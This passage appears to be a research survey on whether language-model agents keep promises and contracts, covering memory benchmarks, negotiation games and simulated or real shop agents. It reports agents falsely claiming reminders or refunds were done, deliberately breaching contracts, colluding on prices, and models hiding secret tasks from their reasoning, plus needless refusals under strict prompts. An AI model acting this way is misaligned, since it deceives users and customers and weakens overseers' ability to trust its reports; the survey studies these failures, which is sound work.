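The best published result in July was 65.1%. This was the average of eight models under the best of eight set-ups, in which agents could choose to receive periodic reminders to check the channels. The abstract attributes the 65.1% to a GPT-5.4 agent, but GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with that set-up, the highest score in any of the 64 runs.

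The agent heard about seven of the errands on one day and had to carry them out on a later day. A day has 10 to 13 steps, so some of these intentions were probably ten or more steps old. Under the best set-up, the eight models together carried out 50% of these errands, compared with roughly 60% of all due errands, going by the published totals. This suggests that older intentions are harder to carry out, but the gap is modest and is based on only 56 attempts.

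In another set-up, the agents kept a to-do list. False alarms fell from 199 to 134, but the agents also carried out slightly fewer of the errands from earlier days, 21 instead of 25. The drop in errands could be chance, but the instructions also limited the list to five entries and told agents to keep the most urgent ones, which makes it easy to lose a promise that isn't due until the following week.

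Later systems did much better on the same simulated week. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) stored each intention as a trigger, an action and a status, and used ordinary program code to narrow down which ones might be due. This raised DeepSeek-Chat's score from 67.7% to 82.9% and reduced the number of errands it missed from earlier days from four of seven to none. Six general-purpose memory systems instead lowered its score to between 46.5% and 58.3%.

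Remembering an intention too readily can also cause errors. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an errand to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two memory systems proposed the call too early because something related had come up, and one proposed it again after the user had cancelled it. The researchers' own system scored between 70% and 76% with five models. When they made it discard its stored intentions at every new event, the scores of two Claude models fell by only about two points, so most of its advantage must have come from something other than keeping intentions over time, perhaps from judging more carefully when to act. With these two models, the system also learned from the benchmark's scoring after each simulated day, which the competing systems apparently did not.

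### Forgetting within a single answer

A model can overlook an instruction that is only a few hundred words old. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (March 2026), Mittal gave o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B a writing task with a formatting rule, then added a second task to the same prompt. Compliance with the rule fell by 2% to 21% according to the abstract, and by 1 to 19.5 percentage points in the main results. The largest drop came after five added maths problems. For example, o4-mini went from 86.1% to 66.7%.

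Compliance fell most for rules about how to end the answer. Adding a single maths problem cut DeepSeek's compliance with one of these rules by 50 points, though Mittal tested only six prompts per rule. Compliance with rules against using commas or certain words hardly fell. Non-aggression pacts also forbid something, so agents may keep them fairly reliably, but perhaps only while the text of the pact is in view. Salle and colleagues found that summaries are especially prone to dropping such prohibitions.

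Highlighting the rule and repeating a reminder at the end of the prompt brought compliance to 90–100%. This probably overstates the effect of reminders, because the prompts with reminders also left out the original writing task. The model had less to do, which may be why it often did better than it had without any added task.

### Keeping a story straight

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested commitments over far more turns. Its benchmark, NCP-Bench, turns 100 film plots into interactive stories. One model narrates and another plays a character who tries to skip ahead or rewrite events. Each story has fixed rules, such as that a betrayal may happen only after an alliance has formed. A third model checks every reply, and the run ends at the first confirmed contradiction. GPT-5.2 completed 20 turns without a confirmed contradiction in 42% of the stories,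 and the other five models did worse.

The most common of these failures was contradicting an established fact, such as where a character was standing, and most were not broken commitments. GPT-5.2 broke one of the story's rules in 24 of 100 runs, which lasted 33 turns on average, or about once in 137 turns. Kimi-K2.5 broke one about once in five turns. The benchmark's designers set these rules, so the narrator never promised to follow them, but they apply from the start of the story.

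Pressure from the player seems to matter more than the length of the story. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's runs lasted twice as long, yet it broke a rule in 9% of them instead of 26%, or about a sixth of the original rate per turn. A cooperative player probably also creates fewer chances to break a rule. A memory system reduced the share of runs with a broken rule from 26% to 4%, but the share in which the narrator ignored what the player had just done rose from 13% to 38%. Summaries of earlier events may have preserved the rules but lost recent detail.

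Another benchmark, *NeuroState-Bench* (Jia, 2026), is meant to measure whether agents preserve their commitments during a task, but its scoring is too unreliable to use here. Two people reviewed 96 answers that the scoring program had marked wrong and judged 45 to be right and 15 unclear. Of the eight answers marked wrong about goals that the agent had to keep in mind for later, seven were right. Jia also shows the model the full task again with each question, so the benchmark tests recall on request.

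### Promises that were impossible from the start

Some promises fail because the agent could never have kept them. A chatbot that runs only when the user sends a message can't remind anyone tomorrow. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues called such a promise an empty commitment and distinguished it from two related failures. In one, the agent has a reminder tool and promises a reminder but doesn't call the tool, which leaves the promise "unanchored". In the other, it reports "Done! Reminder set" when it has set nothing. All three failures can be detected from the reply itself, without waiting until the next day.

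The researchers sent 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3). When the models had no tools and no information about their limits, 45.9% of their replies failed. Of all replies, 37.2% made empty commitments and 8.7% falsely reported that the task was done. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3.

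Adding tools reduced failures but did not eliminate them. The failure rate was 32.8% with basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. It fell to 28.8% with the addition of memory between conversations, 23.7% with a way to pass requests to human staff, and 14.8% with a scheduler. Even with a scheduler, the models did not make a tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. With the memory tool, 10.4% of replies contained a false claim that something had been saved.

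The 45.9% failure rate probably overstates the rate in everyday use. After allowing for their checker's false alarms, Tang and colleagues put the rate at at least 31.5%. Also, about half of the requests came from handwritten templates, which led to failures 51.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for requests based on real voice commands and 12.0% for those based on customer-support messages.

A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of replies under the same conditions and never falsely reported an action in 5,860 replies. It usually said that it couldn't do what the user wanted. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the whole study, including its own replies, but a bias in its own favour is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

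Tang and colleagues then tried three fixes on the small models. They told the model what it could and couldn't do after its reply, gave it strict instructions never to promise anything it had not scheduled, or ran the checker on each reply and had the model rewrite the ones that failed. The changes are in percentage points:

| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
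|---|---|---|---|
| State the limits | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give strict instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Without tools, the model can't do anything the users want, so no refusal is needless. With a scheduler, strict instructions led models to refuse to set reminders that they could have set. Rewriting the flagged replies appears to work best, but the same checker that flagged them also scored the new versions, which probably inflates the result. Rewriting also never adds the missing tool call, so the user gets an honest answer but still no reminder.

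Agents in strategy games also make promises they can't keep. For example, o3 promised not to pester Kimi-K2 in future games, but it had no way to remember the promise. A player might also promise to support an attack on a province that its army can't reach. A program that checks moves against the rules could flag that promise before the player sends it.

A game agent doesn't need a scheduler to act on a promise later, because the program runs it again every turn. But it may need to write the promise in its notes, just as an agent that relies on a scheduler needs to make a tool call. Researchers could check the notes for a new pact right after each negotiation. If the pact isn't there and the agent won't see the original messages again, the pact is at risk as soon as the agent makes it.

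### How to tell a lapse from a betrayal

Suppose Yellow attacks Blue in turn 17 despite their pact. The simplest way to check whether Yellow remembered the pact is to ask it what it has agreed with Blue. The question would also remind Yellow of the pact, so researchers should ask it in a copy of the game, as Zhang and colleagues did with their dialogues. If Yellow can't describe the pact there, it almost certainly didn't betray Blue knowingly. Even if it can, it may have overlooked the pact when it attacked, just as GPT-4o could say where the cello was but often failed to mention it.

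A reminder just before the decision is more informative because an agent that overlooked the pact should then attack less often, while one that had already decided to betray Blue should attack anyway. Wang and colleagues compared matched copies of this kind in their email experiment, and restating the instruction prevented unauthorised deletions in some sessions but not in others. The agent had nothing to gain from deleting emails, so breaking an instruction despite a reminder isn't always a betrayal.

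Varying the stakes works well for telling lapses from betrayal when a player has promised to act. If Yellow doesn't send promised support that it could give without any disadvantage to itself, a lapse or a mistake is likely. If it fails to send support only when it would gain by keeping its army at home, that suggests betrayal. The test is harder to interpret for a promise not to attack, because a player that has forgotten the pact will also attack more often when it would gain by attacking. A player that forgets such a promise may still keep it if it has little reason to attack. In the email experiment, the instruction was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions, but the agent deleted emails without permission in only 28 of those.

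Researchers can get around this by running the same position in three versions. Suppose they make 100 copies of each version and count Yellow's attacks:

| Version of turn 17 | Attacks in 100 copies |
|---|---|
| All messages about the pact removed | 80 |
| Pact left in the history, no reminder | 60 |
| Pact left in the history, reminder before the decision | 40 |

Assume that a Yellow that overlooks the pact behaves as in the first row, and one that considers it behaves as in the third. The 60 attacks in the middle row are then what we would expect if Yellow overlooked the pact in half of the copies. Those 50 copies produce 40 attacks, which are lapses, and the other 50 produce 20 attacks, which are betrayals. In general,

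share that overlooked the pact = (attacks without reminder − attacks with reminder) / (attacks without pact − attacks with reminder)

Researchers can check this estimate against Yellow's private reasoning. If Yellow mentions the pact there in far more than 20 of the 60 attacks, the estimate of betrayal is too low. A reminder may also do more than help Yellow remember the pact, for instance by suggesting that somebody is watching. To test for this, researchers could add a reminder of similar length about something irrelevant and see whether Yellow still attacks less often.

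The same method could be applied to positions that differ only in the age of the pact, to test whether age might weaken a promise by making the agent forget it or by making the agent less willing to keep it. If Yellow overlooks the older pact more often, but attacks equally often under either pact when reminded of it, then age has affected only its memory. Nobody seems to have run this experiment in a strategy game.

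### When another player gains from the lapse

In the errand and dialogue tests, the user wants the agent to remember and nobody tries to distract it, but in a strategy game, Green may gain if Yellow forgets its pact with Blue. Green could send Yellow an urgent request just before orders are due, which might have the same effect as the competing requests that halved GPT-4.1's success rate. If Yellow writes its own notes, it may also benefit from leaving out a pact that has become inconvenient. Its later attack would then look like a lapse, although Yellow may have dropped the pact deliberately. Researchers would have to examine the turn in which the pact disappeared from the notes as well as the turn of the attack.

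Blue can easily guard against this by mentioning the pact whenever the two negotiate. Doing so keeps the pact in Yellow's recent messages, where it is harder to overlook, but does not protect Blue if Yellow has decided to attack.

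## Contracts, renegotiation and breach

In trade, one side often has to deliver before the other pays, so a promise can come due long after the deal is made. In 2026, several teams placed language models in such deals and kept the terms visible to them. An agent that breaks an agreement under these conditions has probably not forgotten it, but may have misread the terms or been unable to meet them.

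### Eleven weeks of deliveries and payments

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a customer orders meals from a caterer. The two sides negotiate in ordinary language, then carry out the contract over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients, cooks and delivers in even-numbered weeks. Ingredients can spoil, arrive short or rise in price, and only the caterer sees this. After signing, the two can't talk or change the terms. Nobody enforces the contract, but either side can stop paying or delivering if the other breaks it.

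Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, but left out clauses about what should happen if something went wrong. 15% of the deals gave at least one side lower expected earnings than having no deal.

To study performance, Sajja and colleagues used 180 contracts that they had generated themselves, so the models were carrying out promises they had not negotiated. Each model played against a program that keeps the contract until the other side breaks it, then stops cooperating. The models were the first to break these shares of the contracts:

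| Model | As customer | As caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |

Bad luck explains little of the models' breaches. A program that tried to keep every contract broke 3% of them when it played the caterer and none when it played the customer. The models also broke contracts with easy terms about as often as those with hard terms.

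GPT-5.6 Sol usually paid until all the food had arrived, then withheld the last payment. It kept to the contract in 83% of its turns but broke 90% of its contracts. Skipping only the last of six payments in 90% of contracts would mean complying in 85% of turns, so most of its breaches probably involved a single payment. DeepMind's Learned Deviator similarly kept many promises and profitably broke one.

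The promise to make the last payment is about 11 weeks old when it comes due, which makes it one of the oldest promises in this literature. But GPT-5.6 Sol probably breaks it because it is the only payment the caterer can't punish the customer for withholding, not because the promise is old. Researchers could test this by comparing how often GPT-5.6 Sol withholds the same final payment in three-week and eleven-week contracts.

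Most of the customers' breaches seem to have been deliberate. Claude Opus 5.5 read the models' reasoning and classed 94% of the customers' breaches this way, compared with 56% of the caterers'. The other breaches came from misread terms or poor planning, such as buying too few ingredients. Sajja and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. In one example, Claude Opus 5 was the caterer and stopped delivering partway through the contract because the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of cooking.

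The standard prompt told the models to maximise their own payoff. Telling them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breach rates from 16–90% to 3–13%. So the models can keep an eleven-week contract, but doing so cost them money. With both additions, customers earned roughly as much as the program that always complied, and caterers earned much less than it.

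### Promising to pay for another player's moves

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) use a board game called CT-Bench, in which players make promises that are tested later in the game. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 coloured squares from one corner to the opposite corner. Entering a square costs one chip of its colour. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the goal. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and a player who doesn't scores nothing.

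In the main version, players can't swap chips. They promise to pay for a certain number of each other's later moves, and when a move comes up, the player who promised can refuse to pay.

On one board, two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated a binding contract before the first move. Each planned a route over blue, red, blue, red and blue squares to the green goal. They agreed that Blue would supply the chips for all the blue squares on both routes and Red the chips for all the red and green ones. Each would spend six chips, keep ten and score 70, the best possible joint result. During the negotiation, Blue claimed that it could finish alone, which neither player could do, and Red then added a green chip to its offer.

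The same deal would be fragile without enforcement. If the players advance at the same pace, Red needs Blue's help on its first, third and fifth moves, and Blue needs Red's on its second and fourth. Red can't safely refuse to give Blue a chip for its fourth move, because Blue could then refuse to give Red one for its fifth. But if Blue falls two moves behind, Red has already crossed its last blue square when Blue asks for the second red chip. By refusing, Red keeps that chip and the green one and scores 80 instead of 70, while Blue is stuck and scores nothing.

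Wyse and colleagues instructed six models from 2025 to be selfish and had each play against a copy of itself. Without a contract, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises to pay, Qwen-3-30B broke 94%, and the other four broke between 13% and 53%. Forgetting can hardly explain these figures, since every prompt to honour an agreement also lists the agent's past agreements. The researchers don't report how old the promises were, but the shortest route takes six moves, so most were probably a few turns old.

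How often a model keeps its promises also depends on its partner. On boards where each player needed the other, GPT-4.1 kept 81 of its 109 promises to Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept all 81 of its own. When GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen-3-30B, Qwen kept none of its 31 promises and GPT-4.1 kept only 6 of 22. When Qwen moved first, GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43, although Qwen broke 96 of 102. In those games Qwen used GPT-4.1's resources for its own route, then stopped cooperating, and averaged 51.5 points to GPT-4.1's 3.2.

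### Code, conversation or shared points

The researchers then let the players agree on a binding contract before the first move, in one of three forms:

- A code contract lists particular squares and who pays for each. The program transfers the chips automatically, and a player that has run out of the chips it owes scores zero.
- With a natural-language contract, the program keeps the negotiation as it is. Before each move, a judge model, Qwen-3-235B, reads it and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
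- A points contract doesn't mention squares. Each player agrees to hand over up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal, which gives the other player a reason to help it get there.

Players could still make voluntary promises to pay for other moves. The averages over the six models were:

| | No contract | Code | Natural language | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which both reached the goal | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
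| Joint score, as a share of the maximum | 77% | 89% | 75% | 78% |
| Voluntary promises broken | 32% | 29% | 33% | 30% |

Natural-language contracts did worst on boards where players depended on each other most, with each needing two chips from the other. Both players reached the goal in 46% of these games with a natural-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a code contract. Both types of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, too few for both players to finish. Players with a code contract made up more of the shortfall through voluntary promises. Players with a natural-language contract accepted half as many of these promises, often reasoning that the contract already covered their needs.

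Errors by the judge seem a less likely cause. Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among 1,155 moves that the judge approved. They didn't report a similar check of the moves it rejected, so they could have missed cases where it failed to enforce a promise.

A points contract changes what a player gains from helping. On one board, Red could finish alone and Blue needed a single red chip. Red demanded 20 points for it and settled for 18. Withholding the chip would save Red 5 points but forfeit the 18, so even a selfish Red should hand it over. But many points contracts were too one-sided to protect both players. Where only Blue needed help, 39% of these contracts gave points to just one player. That may be why players kept voluntary promises little more often than they did without a contract.

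### When one side has already paid

A contract can also fail to protect a player that has to spend money before the other side commits to a price. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye et al., 2026) illustrates it with a supplier that can adapt a machine for one customer. Adapting costs $8,000 and raises the machine's value to the customer from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else wants it. Once the supplier has spent the money, the customer can offer $1,000. The supplier accepts, because losing $7,000 is better than losing $8,000. A supplier that foresees this doesn't adapt the machine, and the two miss out on a joint gain of $4,000.

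An option to buy at $15,000 solves the problem if the customer has no other way to buy the machine. The customer will use the option only if the machine is worth more than $15,000, so the supplier adapts the machine and earns $7,000. But if the customer can let the option lapse and name a new price, it can offer $1,000 again, and the option no longer protects the supplier.

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play this game. They compared the results with an earlier experiment in which people played for money:

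| Terms | People who adapted | Agents that adapted |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option is the only way to buy | 90.9% | 100% |
| Customer may offer a new price instead | 67.2% | 0% |

One explanation for the human result is that naming a price makes the supplier feel entitled to it. The supplier might then reject an insultingly low offer, and a customer who expects this offers more. But when Yao and colleagues asked agent suppliers that had already adapted the machine to respond to low offers, all 768 accepted.

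The pattern barely changed when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise profit, used plainer rules or added DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Across these versions, 2 of 5,194 suppliers adapted the machine in cases where theory predicted they wouldn't. All the suppliers invested without a contract when they could name the price themselves, so reluctance to invest without a fixed price does not alone explain the pattern.

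These results show that an agent will use every freedom the contract leaves it, and that its partner expects this. They don't show whether agents keep their agreements, because a customer that lets its option lapse breaks no promise. Each game was a single deal, so neither side could punish the other later. The same models might behave differently over 20 deals with one partner.

Pacts in strategy games can create the same problem. When Blue moves its troops away from Yellow's border, the move benefits Blue only while Yellow stays peaceful. Yellow can then demand a province in exchange for continuing the pact, and Blue may have to agree. Blue is likely to rely more on a pact the longer it has lasted, so older pacts could be more open to this kind of pressure.

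### Asking, announcing or saying nothing

Yellow can get out of its pact with Blue in three ways. It can renegotiate by asking Blue to end or change the pact and waiting for an answer. It can announce that the pact no longer covers the eastern border and act on that without Blue's consent. Or it can attack without warning. An announcement doesn't normally release Yellow from its promise, but it does warn Blue.

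The warning can help the other player a lot. In the earlier example with a 60% chance of another turn, Yellow gained from attacking only while Blue's border was open. If Yellow gives a turn's notice, Blue can close the border, and Yellow no longer has a reason to attack. A player that wants to profit from a breach should therefore keep quiet, as Cicero tended to do. An agent that gives notice when it would gain more by staying silent shows some regard for the agreement, even if it then leaves.

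Hardly anyone has tested which of these options language models choose over many rounds. In Sajja and colleagues' test, a caterer whose ingredients become too expensive can only deliver at a loss or break the contract, because it can't send messages. In CT-Bench, the players can't reopen a contract after the first move. Yao and colleagues allow one new offer in one deal. None of these studies can show how often an agent asks to be released, whether its partner agrees, or whether the two keep the revised deal. They also don't test whether an agent would accept the kind of penance that makes a peace agreement renegotiation-proof.

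The catering test could fill part of this gap if the two sides were allowed to talk. Researchers could double the price of ingredients in week 4 in some runs and in week 8 in others, then count how many caterers ask for new terms, announce a change or quietly deliver less. If the same amount of work remained after each price rise, comparing the two dates would also show whether agents handle an older contract differently.

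The parties can also agree on changes in advance. Some of the contracts that Sajja and colleagues generated let the customer deduct money after a short delivery, or let the caterer make up the missing meals later. The models kept breaking contracts with such clauses too, as one would expect if most customers broke them to save money and not because the terms had become impossible to meet.

### Deals that fall short without a breach

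A partner can also receive less than it was promised even if nobody breaks the agreement. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), six simulated countries trade for 20 quarters and negotiate once a year. The simulation carries out every valid deal they sign, so no country can refuse to honor one. But suppose an exporter can produce 100 units and has agreed to sell 90 to one customer and 60 to another. If both customers have equal priority, the first receives 60 and the second 40.

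A new deal can also weaken an old one. When an importer grants one supplier a larger share of its market, the simulation shrinks the other suppliers' shares in proportion. Two suppliers with 50% each would drop to 35% if the importer granted 30% to a third supplier. The simulation doesn't require their consent or count this as a breach. In a negotiated game, the two suppliers would probably see it as a one-sided revision.

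GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, played the countries. With a plain prompt, it accepted 75% of proposals but scored only 57.1 out of 100 on the simulation's index of economic health. A version that learned from the results of its earlier deals accepted 85% and scored 68.8. Kong and colleagues argue that agreement rates are a poor guide to the value of deals, although in their main comparison all five agents rank in the same order by agreement rate and by economic health.

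The version that learns from results also lowers its estimate of a partner's reliability whenever a delivery falls short. So it would treat an honest exporter with too little capacity much like one that cheats.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Contracts are only one way to make agents cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues compared them with repeated play, reputation and mediators in four social dilemmas.

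A mediator is a third party that can move on a player's behalf, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. For example, it might cooperate if both players let it move for them, and defect if only one does. A contract in this study is a set of payments that depend on the players' moves. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If the contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the partner with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

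The six models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In the results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After the more successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners shown | 0.23 | not tested |
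| Reputation, partners' own record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who gradually switch to the models that earn the most, which removes weak players such as GPT-4o. Contracts clearly lead in the mixed group, but repeated play, which has no outside enforcement, does almost as well once the weaker models are gone. Each contract applied to a single move, so the comparison doesn't show whether contracts would hold agents to a promise over many rounds.

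Reputation did worst, perhaps because agents made poor use of the information they had. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) found this problem in negotiations. Five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, while one of them secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. A project needed four of the five votes within 15 rounds. After each negotiation, the agents gave one another trust scores, and they carried only these scores into the next one.

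The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the main setting, at least 82% of the honest agents' assessments gave the saboteur the lowest score by the fifth project. Having the scores did not significantly increase the number of deals unless the researchers also told the agents how to use them. With those instructions, Grok's agreement rate rose from 45.5% to as much as 68.5% in one setting, and Gemini's rose by at most 16 percentage points. The same instructions with random scores produced no significant gain, so the agents needed both the instructions and accurate scores.

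In the setting where Grok gained most, Sarker and colleagues also gave the advice to agents that received the scores calculated without it. Agreement rose by 17 to 31 points, depending on how the agents had calculated the scores. The agents had known whom to distrust but had not used that knowledge when voting.

These scores measure obstruction, not broken promises, because each negotiation ended with the vote and nobody had to carry out the deal. A trust score also records little about an old agreement. A score of 0.3 might make Yellow wary of Blue, but it would not record Yellow's promise to leave Blue's territories alone.

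### Performance with and without enforcement

CT-Bench allows a direct comparison between what agents do under a binding contract and what they do when they are free to refuse. Players with a code contract still made some voluntary promises outside it:

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Voluntary promises broken, code contract | Both reached the goal, no contract | Both reached the goal, code contract |
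|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 7% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 11% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 17% | 43% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 49% | 44% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 47% | 71% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 94% | 26% | 68% |

There is no sign that binding contracts made the models more likely to keep their other promises. Qwen-3-30B is the clearest case. With a code contract, both players reached the goal more than twice as often, but the model broke just as many of the promises it was free to break. Some of these figures are very uncertain, especially the 49% for Qwen-3-235B, and promises made alongside a contract may differ from those made without one.

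The enforced moves alone cannot distinguish Qwen-3-30B from Claude Haiku 4.5, because the program transfers the chips for both. Weaker enforcement hides less of the difference. The Diplomacy agents that faced sanctions could still break a contract, and so could the caterers and customers who were told they would meet again. When such an agent keeps its word, it may do so only because it expects to lose more than it gains from a breach.

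Researchers could test whether enforcing a contract makes agents more likely to keep it on their own later by removing the enforcement partway through a game. Two agents might sign a twenty-round contract that the program enforces for the first ten rounds, after which it tells both that they are free to refuse. A second pair would sign the same contract in round 10, just before the announcement. If the first pair breaks the contract as often as the second, the ten rounds of enforcement did not have this effect.

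## Long-running agents at work

Language models have run real shops for months and simulated ones for a year at a time. They have quoted delivery dates, promised refunds and agreed on prices with rivals, with plenty of other work in between. Their early messages drop out of the context window, as an old pact might in a long game. But these projects track profit more closely than promise-keeping, so the evidence is mostly individual cases. The oldest commitment among them is a rule that an agent set for itself.

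An agent that runs a shop has obligations to both its customers and its operator. When it tells a customer that a refund is on the way, it makes a promise that only the customer can release the shop from. The operator can withdraw its own standing instructions, such as never to sell below cost, at any time. But if the operator bans refunds on Tuesday, an agent that promised one on Monday must either disobey the operator or break its promise to the customer. The operator can avoid this conflict by applying the ban only to new requests.

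### Promises from an office shop

In 2025, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office that sold to employees. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave, restocked the fridge. Claudius, which was at first based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context window.

Anthropic reports that an employee questioned Claudius's 25% staff discount, since nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but went back to offering them within days. It may have lost track of the plan, or customers may have persuaded it to drop the plan, since they often pressed it for discounts. This is only weak evidence about promises, because no customer was relying on the plan.

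Claudius also made promises that it couldn't keep or that nobody could check. It told customers it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. That reply doesn't commit the shop to anything specific, so a judge couldn't mark it as kept or broken.

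In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), its new tools included a database of customers and orders, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering anything. It also had to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request, whereas previously it had named a low price and an optimistic date without checking. Its prices and delivery times tended to increase but became more realistic. Anthropic counts this required check among the changes that helped most, although the better models probably helped too.

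The second-phase promise with the most distant due date never took effect. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for onions to be bought in January. Claudius's manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the price rose, and the engineer would pay the shop if it fell. At a January price of $0.80, the shop would have owed $60. Cash rightly cancelled the plan and apologised, but only after another employee pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.

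Cash also gave Claudius standing instructions, such as to get approval for every financial decision. The approval rule was a weak safeguard. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop more than a discount. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

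### A manager that lost track of its own rule

In August 2026, Andon Labs reported that Luna, an agent it had built, had failed for months to apply a rule. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and manages Andon Market, a real store in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

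The policy seems to have been stored all along, so this looks like a lapse of prospective memory, similar to GPT-4o's failure to mention the cello in the taxi. But the request both reminded Luna of the policy and raised the question of whether to keep the employee, and that question alone might have led to the same recommendation. Luna's warnings show that it had noticed the lateness, so it may have been lenient. Andon Labs could have tested this by asking one copy of Luna only about the policy and another only about the employee.

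Luna also forgot things much sooner. Moneywise, a personal finance site, reports that Luna failed to schedule staff for the store's second day and "routinely overpromised".

These deployments are still small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines, more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in sales. With so few customers, rare kinds of broken promises could easily go unnoticed.

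### Refunds and price pacts in a simulated year

Andon Labs also tests agents in simulated businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, over many millions of tokens. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents sell at the same location. The web page *Andon Labs* quotes a prompt that threatens less profitable agents with shutdown. These prompts give agents a strong reason to break promises that cost money.

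A promised refund falls due almost immediately. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview lied about paying refunds, but it found no such lies from Opus 4.8. In one comparison, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each received hundreds of refund requests, and Opus 4.7 paid none while GPT-5.5 paid all of them. These figures don't show how often the models kept their promises, because a shop that openly refuses a refund hasn't broken a promise.

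At least some of these models seem to have kept track of what they owed. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reasons that it could skip a payment because the customers are only part of the simulation. This reasoning takes the debt into account, so skipping the payment wouldn't be a case of forgetting. But the model might treat real customers differently.

An operator can compare an agent's messages to customers with its payments, but can't count on the agent's reasoning to reveal why a payment is missing. In its safety report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a test in which models had to complete a secret harmful task alongside their main work. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. A newer model could therefore break a promise on purpose and leave less evidence of that in its reasoning.

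Agents keep price agreements with rivals longer than they keep promises of refunds. According to the unofficial site Claude World, Opus 4.6 persuaded three other models in one Arena game to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. In another game, Opus 4.8 joined a similar agreement, raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and noted a few steps later that the collusion had "held perfectly". It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price.

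Fable 5 pursued these deals more often. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose one. Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also had more opportunities because it sent around six times as many messages to other agents. Even allowing for this, it wrote about coordination more than twice as often. In one run, it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

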